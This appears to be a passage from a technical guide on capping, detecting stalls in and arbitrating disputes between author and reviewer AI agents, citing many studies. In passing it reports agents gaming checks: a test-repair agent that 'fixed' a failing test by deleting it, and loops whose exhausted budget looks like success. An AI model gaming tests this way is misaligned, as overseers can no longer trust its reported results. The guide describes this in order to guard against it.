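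The formula assumes that each round is independent of the last and that reviewers are independent of one another, which copies of one model are not. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, ran 30 agents from one model family on 55 real bug reports. In every round, there was at least one task that all 30 agents failed, and on 42% of the tasks most of the agents failed. These agents were writing fixes, not reviewing them, so this is only indirect evidence about reviewers. If four reviewers always agreed, they would act as one. At *f* = 30%, the share of loops still open after three rounds would then fall from 44% to about 3%, but the reviewers would all miss the same bugs.

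Dependence between rounds has the opposite effect. In a standoff like the one over the download limit, the reviewer makes the same mistaken objection in every round. In the extreme case, every reviewer always repeats its first verdict, so a loop still open after the first round never closes. With four independent reviewers, this would happen to 34% of sound changes at *f* = 10% and 76% at *f* = 30%. Raising the cap therefore helps when reviewers object at random, but not when they repeat a mistaken objection.

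### What further rounds achieve

When the work does need repair, each further attempt tends to achieve less. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, had 18 models solve short programming problems and make up to five attempts to repair each failure. They modelled the effectiveness of attempt *t* as E₀e^(−λt), where E₀ is the share of problems solved on the first try and λ measures how quickly repair ability fades. Most models lost 60% to 80% of that ability within two or three attempts. For Microsoft's Phi-4, λ was 0.77, so each attempt achieved a little less than half as much as the one before.

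Part of this decline comes from the test itself, because models solve the easy problems first and the hard ones remain. Most of the models were small, and all are now old. The strongest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved every problem within two attempts, so its decline could not be measured.

Adnan and Kuhn also tried clearing the conversation and starting again once a model's effectiveness had halved, while keeping the total at six attempts. This raised the share of problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved from 72.6% to 82.3%. Seven of the nine models tested improved, and the other two did slightly worse. So before a dispute reaches its cap, it may be worth giving one round to an author agent that hasn't seen the failed attempts.

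Gains also have to shrink because quality has an upper limit. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and a draft starts at 0.7, later rounds can add at most 0.3 in total, so ten rounds can add at most 0.03 each on average. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues proved the general version and found that the gain from each extra round of revision shrank towards zero on real bug reports.

That argument assumes that no round makes the work worse, but some do. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, gave GPT-4o ten secure programs and told it to improve each one ten times, with no person checking in between. After five iterations, critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%. The average program had 2.1 vulnerabilities of any severity at the start and 6.2 in the last three iterations. Instructions to improve security did the least harm but still led to 38 vulnerabilities.

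Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, found that 43.7% of their GPT-4o runs had more vulnerabilities after ten rounds than at the start. They then added a scanner that rejected any change containing a new vulnerability it could recognise. The rate of hidden damage rose from 12.5% to 20.8%, because the scanner detects known bad patterns but not the removal of a protective check. GPT-4o is an old model, and neither experiment had a reviewer whose approval could end the loop. The results are most relevant to an author agent that keeps changing code because it is repeatedly prompted to.

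*Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) offers a formula for how quality can rise and then fall. Let Q be the share of work that is sound, α the chance that a repair fixes faulty work, and β the chance that it damages sound work. If every round triggers a repair, the next round's share is

Q(1 − β) + (1 − Q)α.

Suppose 60% of the work is sound at the start, β is 5%, and α starts at 40% and halves each round, roughly as in Adnan and Kuhn's results. The share of sound work after each of the first five rounds is then 73%, 75%, 74%, 71% and 68%. It peaks after the second round, and by the fifth it is lower than after the first. If the reviewer never objected to sound work, the share would not fall, because needless repairs would not damage that work.

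Reviewers also get less reliable, mostly after the fourth round in tests by Zheng and colleagues. In *More Rounds, More Noise*, reviewers who checked an unchanged document a second time reported an average of 0.37 new real errors and 3.24 new false ones.

Other results favour continuing, at least to a third round. *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) had teams of agents build programs from scratch in 300 runs of three rounds each. After each round, a testing tool listed the requirements the program failed. The score rose in 82.0% of the steps between rounds, and 94.7% of the runs ended with a higher score than they began with. A failed requirement gives the author a definite target, which probably helps explain why these rounds improved the work more often than rounds based on a reviewer's opinion.

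An unproductive first round is not a good reason to stop either. In *GameAnything* (2026), where agents build playable games, two cheap models gained only 0.8 and 1.1 points in the first round of refinement, which could have been chance. After three rounds they had gained 14.8 and 7.6 points. Still, the money might have been better spent on a stronger author. One of the two, Qwen3.8-Flash, reached 50.0 points after three rounds for $1.90 per task. The other, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 51.4 without refinement for $0.26.

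Three rounds is a sensible starting cap when findings depend on a model's judgement. The cap can reasonably be higher when each finding comes with a failing test, because the author can then check its own fix and the reviewer is less likely to be wrong.

### What happens at the limit

Agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, already have limits. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several. OpenAI's Agents SDK has a maximum number of turns, LangGraph a recursion limit, and CrewAI a maximum number of iterations. Microsoft's AutoGen lets developers set a maximum number of turns or a condition that ends the conversation. These settings do not all count the same thing, and a turn or an iteration is usually much smaller than a round of review. Defaults can also change between versions, so setting the limit explicitly is safer.

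What a program does when it reaches a limit matters as much as where the limit is set. OpenAI's SDK raises a MaxTurnsExceeded error, which halts the run unless the surrounding program handles it. Other systems return what they have. One protocol in Qiu and Gill's paper stops after two rounds and accepts the code even if the reviewers have not. When a customer reaches their monthly spending cap, Anthropic's Code Review skips the review and leaves a comment explaining why. A review that times out posts no findings, is not retried and does not block the merge.

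A program that receives only the final code cannot determine whether the reviewers approved it or the budget ran out, so the loop needs to record an exit reason, such as converged, cap reached or error. Macedo wants every loop to end in a named state and never to count an exhausted budget as success. Of the 50 publicly shared loops that Macedo examined, 74% had named final states.

The last draft may not be the best one. In one run in *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen*, the third round repaired profile editing but broke search, messaging and several other features, and the score dropped from 80.9 to 66.0. If the loop saves each draft with its test results, it can go back to the best one. Limits can also cut off a round halfway. The same study allowed 90 minutes per round, and one model often ran out of time with parts of the program missing. The loop can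 avoid most of this by checking the remaining budget before each round and not starting a round that the budget probably can't cover.

### Covering the whole loop

A limit works only if it covers the whole loop in which the agents trigger each other. Suppose the author and the reviewer of the invoice feature may each take twenty turns per run. The author finishes in twelve turns and pushes its change, which triggers a review. The reviewer finishes in eight and posts a finding, which triggers the author again. Neither agent reaches its limit because the count restarts at zero with every run, so the loop can go on forever. The program has to store the number of rounds somewhere that persists between runs, such as the pull request's record.

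Nested limits also multiply. If a loop allows five rounds, each of the two agents may take twenty turns per round, and each turn may try a failing model call up to three times, the loop can make 600 calls before it stops.

Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan (for "infinite agentic loop"), a tool that looks for missing limits in an agent's source code without running it. It traces the paths by which a model's output can lead to another model call, including paths that run through a framework and do not look like loops in the code. It then checks whether a limit covers each path. It does not count an exit that depends on a model's output as a limit, so a rule like "continue until the reviewer is satisfied" would not count.

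In July 2026, Hou and colleagues reported that IAL-Scan had flagged 74 possible failures across 6,549 public projects. They confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects. Fourteen of these were conversations between several agents with no limit on turns, the type closest to an author–reviewer loop. Another confirmed failure was in an assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returned an empty or malformed answer, the program added a message asking for a proper one and called the model again, with no limit on retries. Each retry made the history longer and the next call more expensive.

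Fewer than 1% of the projects had a confirmed failure, but the true rate is probably higher. IAL-Scan handles only Python programs built with one of eight frameworks, and the researchers found seven more failures that it had missed. It would also have trouble finding the loop in the invoice example if the triggers were in the code-hosting service's settings, because then neither agent's code would contain the loop.

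IAL-Scan also leaves out loops that have a working limit but make no progress, because progress depends on what the agents write when the loop runs, which their source code does not show. A loop capped at fifty rounds would pass the check even if the agents repeated themselves from round two onward. As *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) points out, a round counter takes no account of content, so stopping such a loop early means comparing what the agents produce from one round to the next.

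## Detecting a stuck dispute before the limit

A loop capped at ten rounds runs all ten even if the agents have been repeating themselves since the second. At the token counts assumed in the earlier cost example, a program that detects the repetition and stops after three rounds saves 80% of the input tokens. To do that, it has to compare each round with earlier ones and distinguish a stuck dispute from a slow repair.

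### Two counters

The simplest comparison comes from research on debate, in which language models answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again. *HCP-MAD* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) pairs two models from different companies, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 32B. Each model first answers alone, and if the answers match, the program accepts them. Otherwise the models debate for up to three rounds, and the program updates two counters after each round.

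One counter detects a standoff. It goes up by one when both agents repeat their own previous answers, and it returns to zero when either agent changes. If the agents answer A and B three times running (AB, AB, AB), it reaches 2. The other counter detects swaps. It goes up by one when each agent gives the answer that the other gave in the round before, as in AB, BA, AB, and otherwise returns to zero. In symbols, the standoff counter after round *t* is

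D(t) = (D(t − 1) + 1) × d(t),

where d(t) is 1 if both answers stayed the same and 0 if not, so any change multiplies the count by zero. The swap counter has the same form. When either counter reaches 2, the debate ends and a larger group of models votes on the answer.

A threshold of 1 would cut off some useful debates. An agent may keep its answer for a round while it checks the other's argument, and two agents may persuade each other at the same time.

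Liu and colleagues give several examples. One question is how many hours a week a man spends writing letters, and the right answer is 3. Another is which stars two instruments can detect, and the right answer is D.

| Round | Letters: answers | Standoff counter | Stars: answers | Swap counter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 and 3 | 0 | B and D | 0 |
| 1 | 6 and 3 | 1 | D and B | 1 |
| 2 | 6 and 3 | 2, debate ends | A and D | 0 |
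| 3 | | | C and B | 0, limit reached |

On the stars question, the agents swapped answers once and then moved on to others, so neither counter reached 2 and the debate ran until the limit. The counters would also miss a review loop in which the reviewer raises a new objection every round.

The paper's example of a repeated swap doesn't fit its own formula. The agents swap answers once, then both repeat the answers they just gave. That should reset the swap counter to zero, but in the example the counter reaches the threshold. This may only be a misprint, but it's worth testing such counters on a few made-up sequences before relying on them.

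The debate's adaptive stopping rules, which include the counters, saved a modest number of tokens. On 1,474 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic subjects, the full system used an average of 1,977 tokens per question. Without the rules, it used 2,753 and got almost the same share right (86.0% against 86.3%). On 198 harder science questions, the rules saved 11%. In both sets, a program can tell whether two answers match by comparing their letters.

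### The counters in code review

Code review has no answer letters, but after each review a program can compare which blocking findings are open, using their identifiers in the findings record, and which version of the file was reviewed, using its hash. A hash is a short string calculated from the file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, and different files almost never do.

Each finding should have its own standoff counter, because the agents may be stuck on one finding while they settle others. The counter goes up when the reviewer keeps a finding open after the author has answered it and neither side has added evidence. It returns to zero if the author's reply includes new evidence, such as the server's settings. To detect alternations, the program counts how often the file and its open findings return to an earlier state after a change.

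Suppose the first version of the invoice code returns an empty result when an invoice is missing. The reviewer objects that there is no error message and that nothing limits downloads. The author adds the message and replies that the server already limits downloads. The reviewer then objects that the error breaks the account page and repeats its objection about the limit. The author restores the empty result and repeats its reply.

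| Review | Code | Open blocking findings | Standoff counter, download limit | Returns to an earlier state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version A | No download limit; no error message | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Version B | No download limit; error breaks the page | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Version A | No download limit; no error message | 2 | 1 |

By the third review, the standoff counter for the download limit has reached its threshold of 2. One return to an earlier state is also enough to stop the argument about the error message. In a debate, the first swap is visible because the two answers change places, but in code the first change looks like an ordinary revision, and the pattern is visible only when the code returns to its earlier state. One return in code therefore takes as many steps as two swaps in a debate. A single standoff counter for the whole state would have stayed at zero, because the code changed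 every time.

The program can now take the stuck findings out of the loop and let the agents continue with any others. If the cap is three rounds, the counters save almost nothing because the loop is about to end anyway. They save more when the cap is higher, which is reasonable when findings come with failing tests.

*CUDABeaver* (2026), a benchmark in which models repair broken programs for graphics processors, uses similar signals. It ends a run as soon as the code's hash matches that of any earlier attempt, or when the same error appears three times in a row. Two different files are very unlikely to share a hash, so the paper describes the hash check as free of false positives. The check can still stop a dispute too early, because an author agent can have a good reason to return to an earlier version, for example to remove credit-note code that it should never have added. Requiring the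 old finding to be open again as well, as in the invoice example, avoids this.

Comparing files exactly also misses many stalls. The benchmark reports the main kind of stall for six models. Only two of them mostly resubmitted their previous code unchanged, while the other four mostly kept changing the code as the same error persisted. The counter for each finding is therefore likely to catch more stalls than the hash.

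The right threshold depends on what the program counts. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, has a stuck detector, on by default, that compares the content of an agent's actions and ignores details such as identifiers. It flags an agent after four identical actions with identical results, or after six cycles of alternating between two actions. Both thresholds are higher than Liu and colleagues' threshold of 2, which makes sense because one action takes much less work than a round of review, and an agent may have to check several times whether a server has started.

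### Comparing drafts by meaning

When an author agent rewords a paragraph without changing its content, the hash still changes, so for prose a program can compare embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* tests this on a loop in which a writer drafts an answer and a critic comments on it. The program measures the distance between the embeddings of each draft and the previous one, where 0 means they point the same way. It stops the loop when the distance stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row.

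The two-round requirement is a *patience window*, which keeps one small revision from ending the loop. It is needed because the distances between drafts shrank on average, but shrank steadily in only about 5% of runs. For one question in the study, whether cypress and ajuga are both genera, the distances between successive drafts were 0.144, 0.027 and 0.007, so the loop stopped after four drafts instead of six. By then the answer to this yes-or-no question had grown from 16 words to 162.

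The study generated one set of six drafts for each question and replayed every stopping rule on that set, so that no rule would look better only because the writer happened to do well in its run. A judge model scored quality from 0 to 1. Running all six rounds, the baseline for the other rules, scored 0.670 on the 60 test questions.

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
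| Meaning stops changing | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Critic approves | 6.00 | no change | no change |
| Always three rounds | 3.00 | −53% | +0.001 |
| First draft only | 1.00 | −86% | +0.030 |
| All signals, with quality judged every round | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Best draft, chosen with hindsight | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

The embedding signal saved 38% of the tokens at about the same quality, but a cap of three rounds saved more. Waiting for the critic's approval saved none, because on average the loop ran to its cap. Of the signals, judging quality every round ended the loop soonest, but it more than doubled token use. In the tuning runs, it averaged 27,130 tokens over 2.6 rounds, while three rounds of writing and criticism alone used 5,217.

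The best draft was often not the last one. Choosing the best draft with hindsight scored 0.785, which is 0.085 above keeping the first draft (the best practical rule) and 0.115 above running all six rounds. The true gap is probably smaller, because the judge's scores are noisy and the highest of six noisy scores is partly luck. Still, the gap is another reason to save every version and return the best instead of the last. Finding the best version is easier with code than with prose, because running the tests on each version takes few tokens. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* sensibly suggests replacing the saved version only when a new one beats it by a clear margin in repeated checks.

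These results all come from one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which was used as writer, critic and judge. The questions needed only short answers, and the first draft was often right, so further rounds had little to improve. A loop working on a large code change could behave differently.

Embeddings also suit prose better than code. Adding the missing ownership check to the invoice feature might take one line in a 400-line file, and the file's embedding would hardly change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests treating steadily shrinking code changes as a sign of stagnation. This signal has the same problem, because the last change before a loop succeeds may well be the smallest.

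### Combining signals

Requiring two signals to agree can reduce false alarms. *AstroReview* ends its loop early only if the new draft's embedding has a similarity above 0.90 to the previous draft's and the review score has changed by less than one point. Otherwise the loop runs to its cap of three rounds. It therefore continues after superficial edits if the score is still changing, and after a substantial rewrite if the score happens to stay the same, since a model's scores vary by chance.

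The system's own results show why the score would be a poor signal on its own. The first revision raised the average score by 0.99 points, just under the threshold, yet the reviewer's acceptance rate rose from about 33% to 99%. That rate reflects only the reviewer's opinion, and in a separate test, a single reviewer of this kind rejected just 58% of the abstracts that the researchers had deliberately spoiled.

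The gate also can't distinguish a standoff from a finished draft. If the writer barely edits the text and the reviewer repeats its comments and score, both signals favour stopping, and the loop ends as if the work were done. The program would also have to check for open findings.

### Adding up evidence over several rounds

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) uses a statistical test that Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s. After each round, a judge model scores the agents' agreement from 0 to 1. The program uses scores from earlier debates to estimate how likely the new score is if the debate has converged and if it hasn't. It divides the first likelihood by the second and adds the logarithm of the result to a running total.

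With an error rate of 5% allowed in each direction, the debate ends with consensus when the total reaches +2.94 and with "no consensus" when it reaches −2.94. Otherwise the agents continue, up to a maximum of eight rounds. Since 2.94 is the natural logarithm of 19, the debate stops when one explanation makes the scores at least 19 times as likely as the other does. In Morandi's worked example, a first score of 0.85 adds 4.71 and ends the debate with consensus. A first score of 0.20 adds −3.93 and ends it without consensus, while a score near 0.55 adds almost nothing, so the agents continue.

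Wald's test is meant to avoid stopping on one ambiguous score, or on two scores that happen to be close. In a simulation, it correctly identified whether a debate had converged 98.3% of the time, after an average of 2.38 rounds. A simpler rule, which stopped when the score changed by no more than 0.05, was right 50.1% of the time, about the same as chance. The comparison favors Wald's test because the simulation drew each round's score independently, so two similar scores in a row were not evidence of convergence, as they might be in a real debate.

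Morandi also ran real debates among GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On school maths problems, the test stopped after 1.01 rounds on average and used 4 model calls per question, compared with 15 for a fixed five rounds. Accuracy was 97% with the test and 99% with five rounds, a difference that could be due to chance. On MMLU, 99.5% of the debates ran to the cap, and the test used about twice as many calls as the fixed five rounds without improving accuracy. The judge's scores averaged 0.95 when the agents ended on a wrong answer and 0.93 when they ended on a right one, so they did not push the running total either way.

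Morandi fitted the score distributions on 40 separate questions per subject, and the overlap on MMLU was already visible in that sample. Anyone who wants to stop a review loop based on a score can make the same check with little effort, by comparing scores from past disputes that ended well with scores from those that ended badly. But 40 questions may be too few. On the maths problems, the agents were right about 99% of the time, so a sample of that size would usually contain at most one debate that ended in a wrong answer.

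### When the blocking findings stop falling

A review loop can also track its count of blocking findings without a judge. After the failed run on changing email addresses, Contrast Security recommended watching this count. The reviewers in that run agreed on the flaw but disagreed on whether the author should reject, strip or ignore the email field. Rejecting returns an error, stripping removes the field and processes the rest of the request, and ignoring leaves the stored address alone while the other changes go through.

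The author chose to reject, the only one of the three options that breaks programs that routinely send the whole record back. Either of the others would probably have closed the bypass without breaking them.

Contrast Security proposes two warning signs, a count of findings that stays flat or rises and a finding that reviewers raise in two consecutive rounds. A person should take over if the number of blocking findings has not fallen between the last two rounds. In this run, that number rose from one in the initial review to seven in round two, and seven were still open at the end. The rule would have stopped the loop by round two, one round before the cap, and recorded that it was stuck. The actual exit looked the same as a successful one.

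The run comes from a company that sells security products, and the company doesn't report in its post how often the same rule would have stopped loops that were about to converge. It would have stopped some. In Calboreanu's nine-round audit, the third round found more defects than the second, so the rule would have handed the audit to a person then, with 16 of the 51 defects still to find.

A patience window helps here too, but it delays the stop. A rule that waits for two consecutive rounds without a fall would never interrupt Calboreanu's audit, because every rise was followed by a fall. But it would not have stopped Contrast Security's run until round three, when the cap ended it anyway.

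A repeated finding can also falsely suggest that a dispute is stuck. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, analysed 5,968 runs in which models repaired configuration code for cloud services, with a security scanner reporting the faults after each attempt. When a repair broke a check that had been passing, the check passed again later in the run in 36.6% of cases, usually after the next repair. Stopping at the first reappearance of a fault would have prevented those recoveries. But some checks kept switching between passing and failing, especially those on access permissions, where the models seemed to move between versions that each satisfied only some of the rules.

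Agyekum and Santos suggest counting the checks that appear, disappear or change status in each round. Rounds that broke something averaged 5.2 such changes, compared with 2.1 in other rounds. They didn't test this as a stopping rule, and they used old models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large. Still, a sudden jump in findings would have been easy to spot in Contrast Security's run.

A falling count can be just as misleading. *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* (2026) describes a test-repair agent that never converged on three of ten groups of tests. In one group, a failing test stopped failing at the seventh retry because it had been deleted. In another, the agent produced 113 consecutive reports, each after using up its 16 retries, without ever creating a test that could run. A loop should therefore check the record for why each finding closed, and carry its counts over between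 runs.

### Which side is right

A stall signal shows that a dispute has stopped making progress, but not who is right. The standoff counter depends only on whether the answers changed, so its value would be the same if the right and wrong answers were swapped. On the question about letters, one agent had the right answer from the start and never persuaded the other. On the question about stars, one agent or the other had the right answer in every round until the last, when neither did.

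The stuck dispute over download limits would likewise look the same whether or not the server limits downloads, so someone has to check its settings.

An agent's refusal to change its answer isn't good evidence that it is right either, because its instructions may have caused the refusal. Liu and colleagues tell an agent in its prompt that keeping its answer for two or more rounds "suggests high confidence" and that it should then be extra cautious about changing it. An agent can follow that advice just as easily when its answer is wrong.

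Agreement after a debate doesn't prove that the answer is right, either. On MMLU, the two models were right 92% of the time when they agreed from the start, but only 64% of the time when they agreed after debating. The questions that led to a debate were harder, so the debate itself may not have lowered accuracy. But a program that treats late agreement as proof would accept a wrong answer in about a third of those cases.

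When a stall signal ends the loop, the system should record "stall detected" as the exit reason, along with the name of the signal and the identifiers of the stuck findings. Whoever takes over also needs the evidence from both sides and the saved versions of the code, including those the author abandoned.

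## Choosing who decides an unresolved dispute

When the loop between author and reviewer agents stops with a finding still in dispute, an arbiter outside the pair has to rule on it. The arbiter can be a test, another model, a group of models or a person. It may accept the work and close the finding, uphold the finding and reject the work, or send the work back once with instructions. If it could send work back repeatedly, it would start a second loop with the same weaknesses as the first.

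The table compares the four. The token figures assume a context of 30,000 tokens, as in the earlier cost example.

| Arbiter | What it sees | What it may order | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A check accepted in advance | The code, and none of the argument | Accept or reject | Seconds or minutes of computing, plus the work of writing it | It tests the wrong thing, or nobody can write one |
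| A third model | The finding, both sides' evidence and the code | Accept, reject or send back | About 30,000 input tokens | It shares the agents' mistakes, or falls for the more persuasive text |
| A vote of five models | The code, and for some voters a summary of the argument | Accept or reject | About 150,000 input tokens | The voters make the same mistake together |
| A person | A note about the dispute, the code and anything else they look up | Accept, reject, send back or change the task | Minutes of attention and often hours of waiting | They answer late, never, or without reading |

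Voting works better for yes-or-no questions than for writing instructions, because five voters may write five different instructions. Contrast Security's reviewers similarly asked for three different repairs.

### A check that both agents accept in advance

When the reviewer reported the missing download limit, it also recorded a test that would settle the dispute: the sixty-first request within a minute should fail. If both agents accept this test before anyone runs it, the result decides the matter and neither has to persuade the other. The test has to run on a copy of the shop that includes the server in front of the application, because the author is relying on that server's limit.

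The agents have to accept the test before it is run because the loser could otherwise object that it measured the wrong thing. *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark that tests coding agents in conversations with simulated users, applies this principle in its scoring. A model judges whether the agent's work meets each requirement, but a pass on the fixed test overrides a negative judgment. If the test fails and the judge claims the work is equivalent, a second model may only approve or reject that claim. If the list of requirements no longer matches the original, the result counts as a failure.

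*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends attaching a test, a replay or a similar check to every claim that a reviewer must establish, and marking the claims that still need expert judgment. An explanation counts as evidence only if it makes such a check possible, so an author agent's reply that the server already limits downloads does not count until it names the settings file.

The check has to be stored where the author agent can't edit it, since an agent under pressure may delete a failing test, as the test-repair agent described earlier did. Tests also can't settle some disputes, such as whether support for credit notes belongs in this change.

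### A third model

Another model can rule on questions of judgment. The adjudicator in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) scores a challenge and its rebuttal. It sides with the higher score only if the gap reaches a set threshold, and otherwise returns "unresolved". With a threshold of 0.2, scores of 0.7 and 0.6 would leave the dispute unresolved. The "unresolved" option is worth copying, because without it the adjudicator would have to pick a side even when the scores are nearly tied.

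Some evidence suggests that having a third model decide helps, though most of the gain seems to come from the exchange before the ruling. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models exchanged feedback once on questions about culture, and a third model ruled on their answers. The third model's rulings beat the single models in 20 of 21 settings, while the two debaters' own answers beat them in 19.

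In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about scientific and technological topics, and weaker models judged which statement was true. Reading the debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop of borderline statistical significance. In most settings, debate gave model judges no gain comparable to the one it gave people.

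A third model's agreement with the reviewer is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the two may make the same mistakes. Choosing a more accurate arbiter doesn't fully solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models, and among models from the same developer or with the same architecture. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language-model judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model, even at high effort.

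The order and length of the answers can also sway a judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the bias towards the first or last answer at up to 10 to 15 percentage points, and recommends judging both orders and recording a tie if the verdict flips. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that swapping positions lowered the accuracy of three models by 6.5 to 11.1 points on a set of deliberately misleading questions. It also found that length affected its five judges differently. Three preferred longer answers even when the extra text was filler, Claude leaned towards shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral.

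An arbiter can also be swayed by how confidently a claim is stated. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o judged much less accurately when its only adviser was confidently wrong. It was steadier when it heard two opposing debaters, but its judgments were then sensitive to which one spoke first. An operator can test whether confident wording sways an arbiter by using a design from *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), which words wrong answers as definitively established and right ones as merely possible.

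The findings record can remove some of these cues. If each side gets one evidence field of fixed length, neither can win by writing more. Before reading either side, the arbiter can also write down what would settle the dispute. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that a judge's preferences shift a lot depending on which pair of answers it is comparing, and that writing the criteria first substantially reduces the shift.

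If the arbiter sends the work back, its instructions should be short. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) found that an agent repairing code in response to review findings often changed more than the finding required and broke something that had worked. This was more likely when the agent received full review comments of over 6,000 characters than when it received summaries of under 1,000. For the invoice feature, "limit downloads to 60 a minute in the invoice route, and change nothing else" is better than a page of analysis.

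### A vote of several models

Adding voters helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, express this as the number of independent judges that a panel is worth. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, that number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

A panel of *n* judges whose errors have correlation ρ is equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges, which is *n* if their errors are unrelated (ρ = 0) and one if they always err together (ρ = 1). GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, and each was right on 91% to 93% of the pairs of answers in one test. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one of them alone. On a second set of questions,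 about safety, the vote was right 68% of the time, while the three judges averaged 71%.

Ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of only 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine is equivalent to 2.0 to 2.4. Mixing strong and weak models adds independent evidence, but the weak models also add errors. On the first test, Hossain and colleagues found that a mixed panel of eleven was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote did slightly worse than the three strong models.

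Letting a panel's judges talk to each other can make its decisions less accurate. In panels of similar models, Carro and colleagues found that judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one, even when the judge with the right answer was more confident. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. But Qiu and Gill report that two reviewing agents that interact can outperform four that don't, so preventing discussion can also lower a panel's performance.

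HCP-MAD, Liu and colleagues' debate system whose stall counters send a question to a vote, is designed to provide both benefits. It adds agents and splits them into two groups. The smaller group solves the question from scratch, without seeing the debate, so the earlier argument can't mislead it. The larger group reads and judges a summary of the final round. If the agents in the smaller group all agree, each of their votes gets a bonus equal to the difference between the group sizes, divided by the size of the larger group.

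With two fresh solvers and three readers, for example, each solver's bonus is (3 − 2) / 3, or a third of a vote. The two bonuses add up to less than one vote, so if an ordinary vote counts as 1, they can only break a tie, such as two votes for A, two for B and one for C. Without the bonus, about four fewer of the 1,474 MMLU questions were answered correctly.

Liu and colleagues also tried other ways to settle the questions the debate left open. The table shows accuracy and average tokens over all questions in MMLU and in GPQA, the set of 198 harder science questions.

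| What settles the open questions | MMLU accuracy | MMLU tokens | GPQA accuracy | GPQA tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | 85.28% | 1,713 | 51.52% | 3,412 |
| Fresh solvers only | 85.89% | 1,753 | 52.53% | 3,612 |
| Readers only | 86.16% | 2,458 | 53.03% | 4,651 |
| Both groups, with the bonus | 86.30% | 1,977 | 54.04% | 3,724 |
| A debate among five agents | 86.36% | 5,224 | 52.53% | 4,698 |

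The mixed vote is a sensible design, but the differences are small. On GPQA, the best and worst rows are five questions apart. The five-agent debate matched the mixed vote on MMLU, at more than twice the price.

Averaged over six test sets, the whole system answered 82.46% of questions correctly using 2,137 tokens per question, compared with 80.09% and 2,638 tokens for the best competing method. Most of that performance comes from the easy questions. On MMLU, only 82 questions reached the vote, and the voters got 51 of them right (62.2%), using an average of 6,736 tokens per question. Newer models would probably score higher than the old ones tested, but the disputes that reach an arbiter will still be hard ones, because the easier ones are settled earlier.

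Adding votes can't supply a fact that no voter can check. For example, if no model can open the server's settings, a vote among five models is still a guess about the download limit.

### Passing a question on when the models are unsure

A panel that agrees may still need to hand the question to a person. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B answer ten-option questions in eight subjects, first alone and then in three rounds of debate. The usual rule, which stops as soon as all three agree, resolved 87.7% to 97.8% of the questions, depending on the subject. Accuracy on the questions it stopped before the last round ranged from 67.9% in law to 94.9% in mathematics. The rule passed no questions to a person, and when the models never agreed, it used their combined last answer.

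The debate produced many of the false agreements. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 questions, and on 469 of these (23.9%) all three settled on the same wrong answer.

Their alternative uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that returns a set of plausible answers instead of one. Each of the three models gives a probability for every option, and the program averages the probabilities for each option. It first does this for calibration questions with known answers and scores each question as 1 minus the average probability given to the correct option, so a high score means that the correct option got a low probability.

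The program then picks a cutoff, q. With 99 calibration questions and an allowed error rate of 5%, q is the 95th smallest score. For a new question, the program keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If q is 0.90, an option needs at least 10%, so options at 72% and 15% would both remain and a person would decide between them. If only one option remains, the system acts on it. If none remain, a person reviews the whole question.

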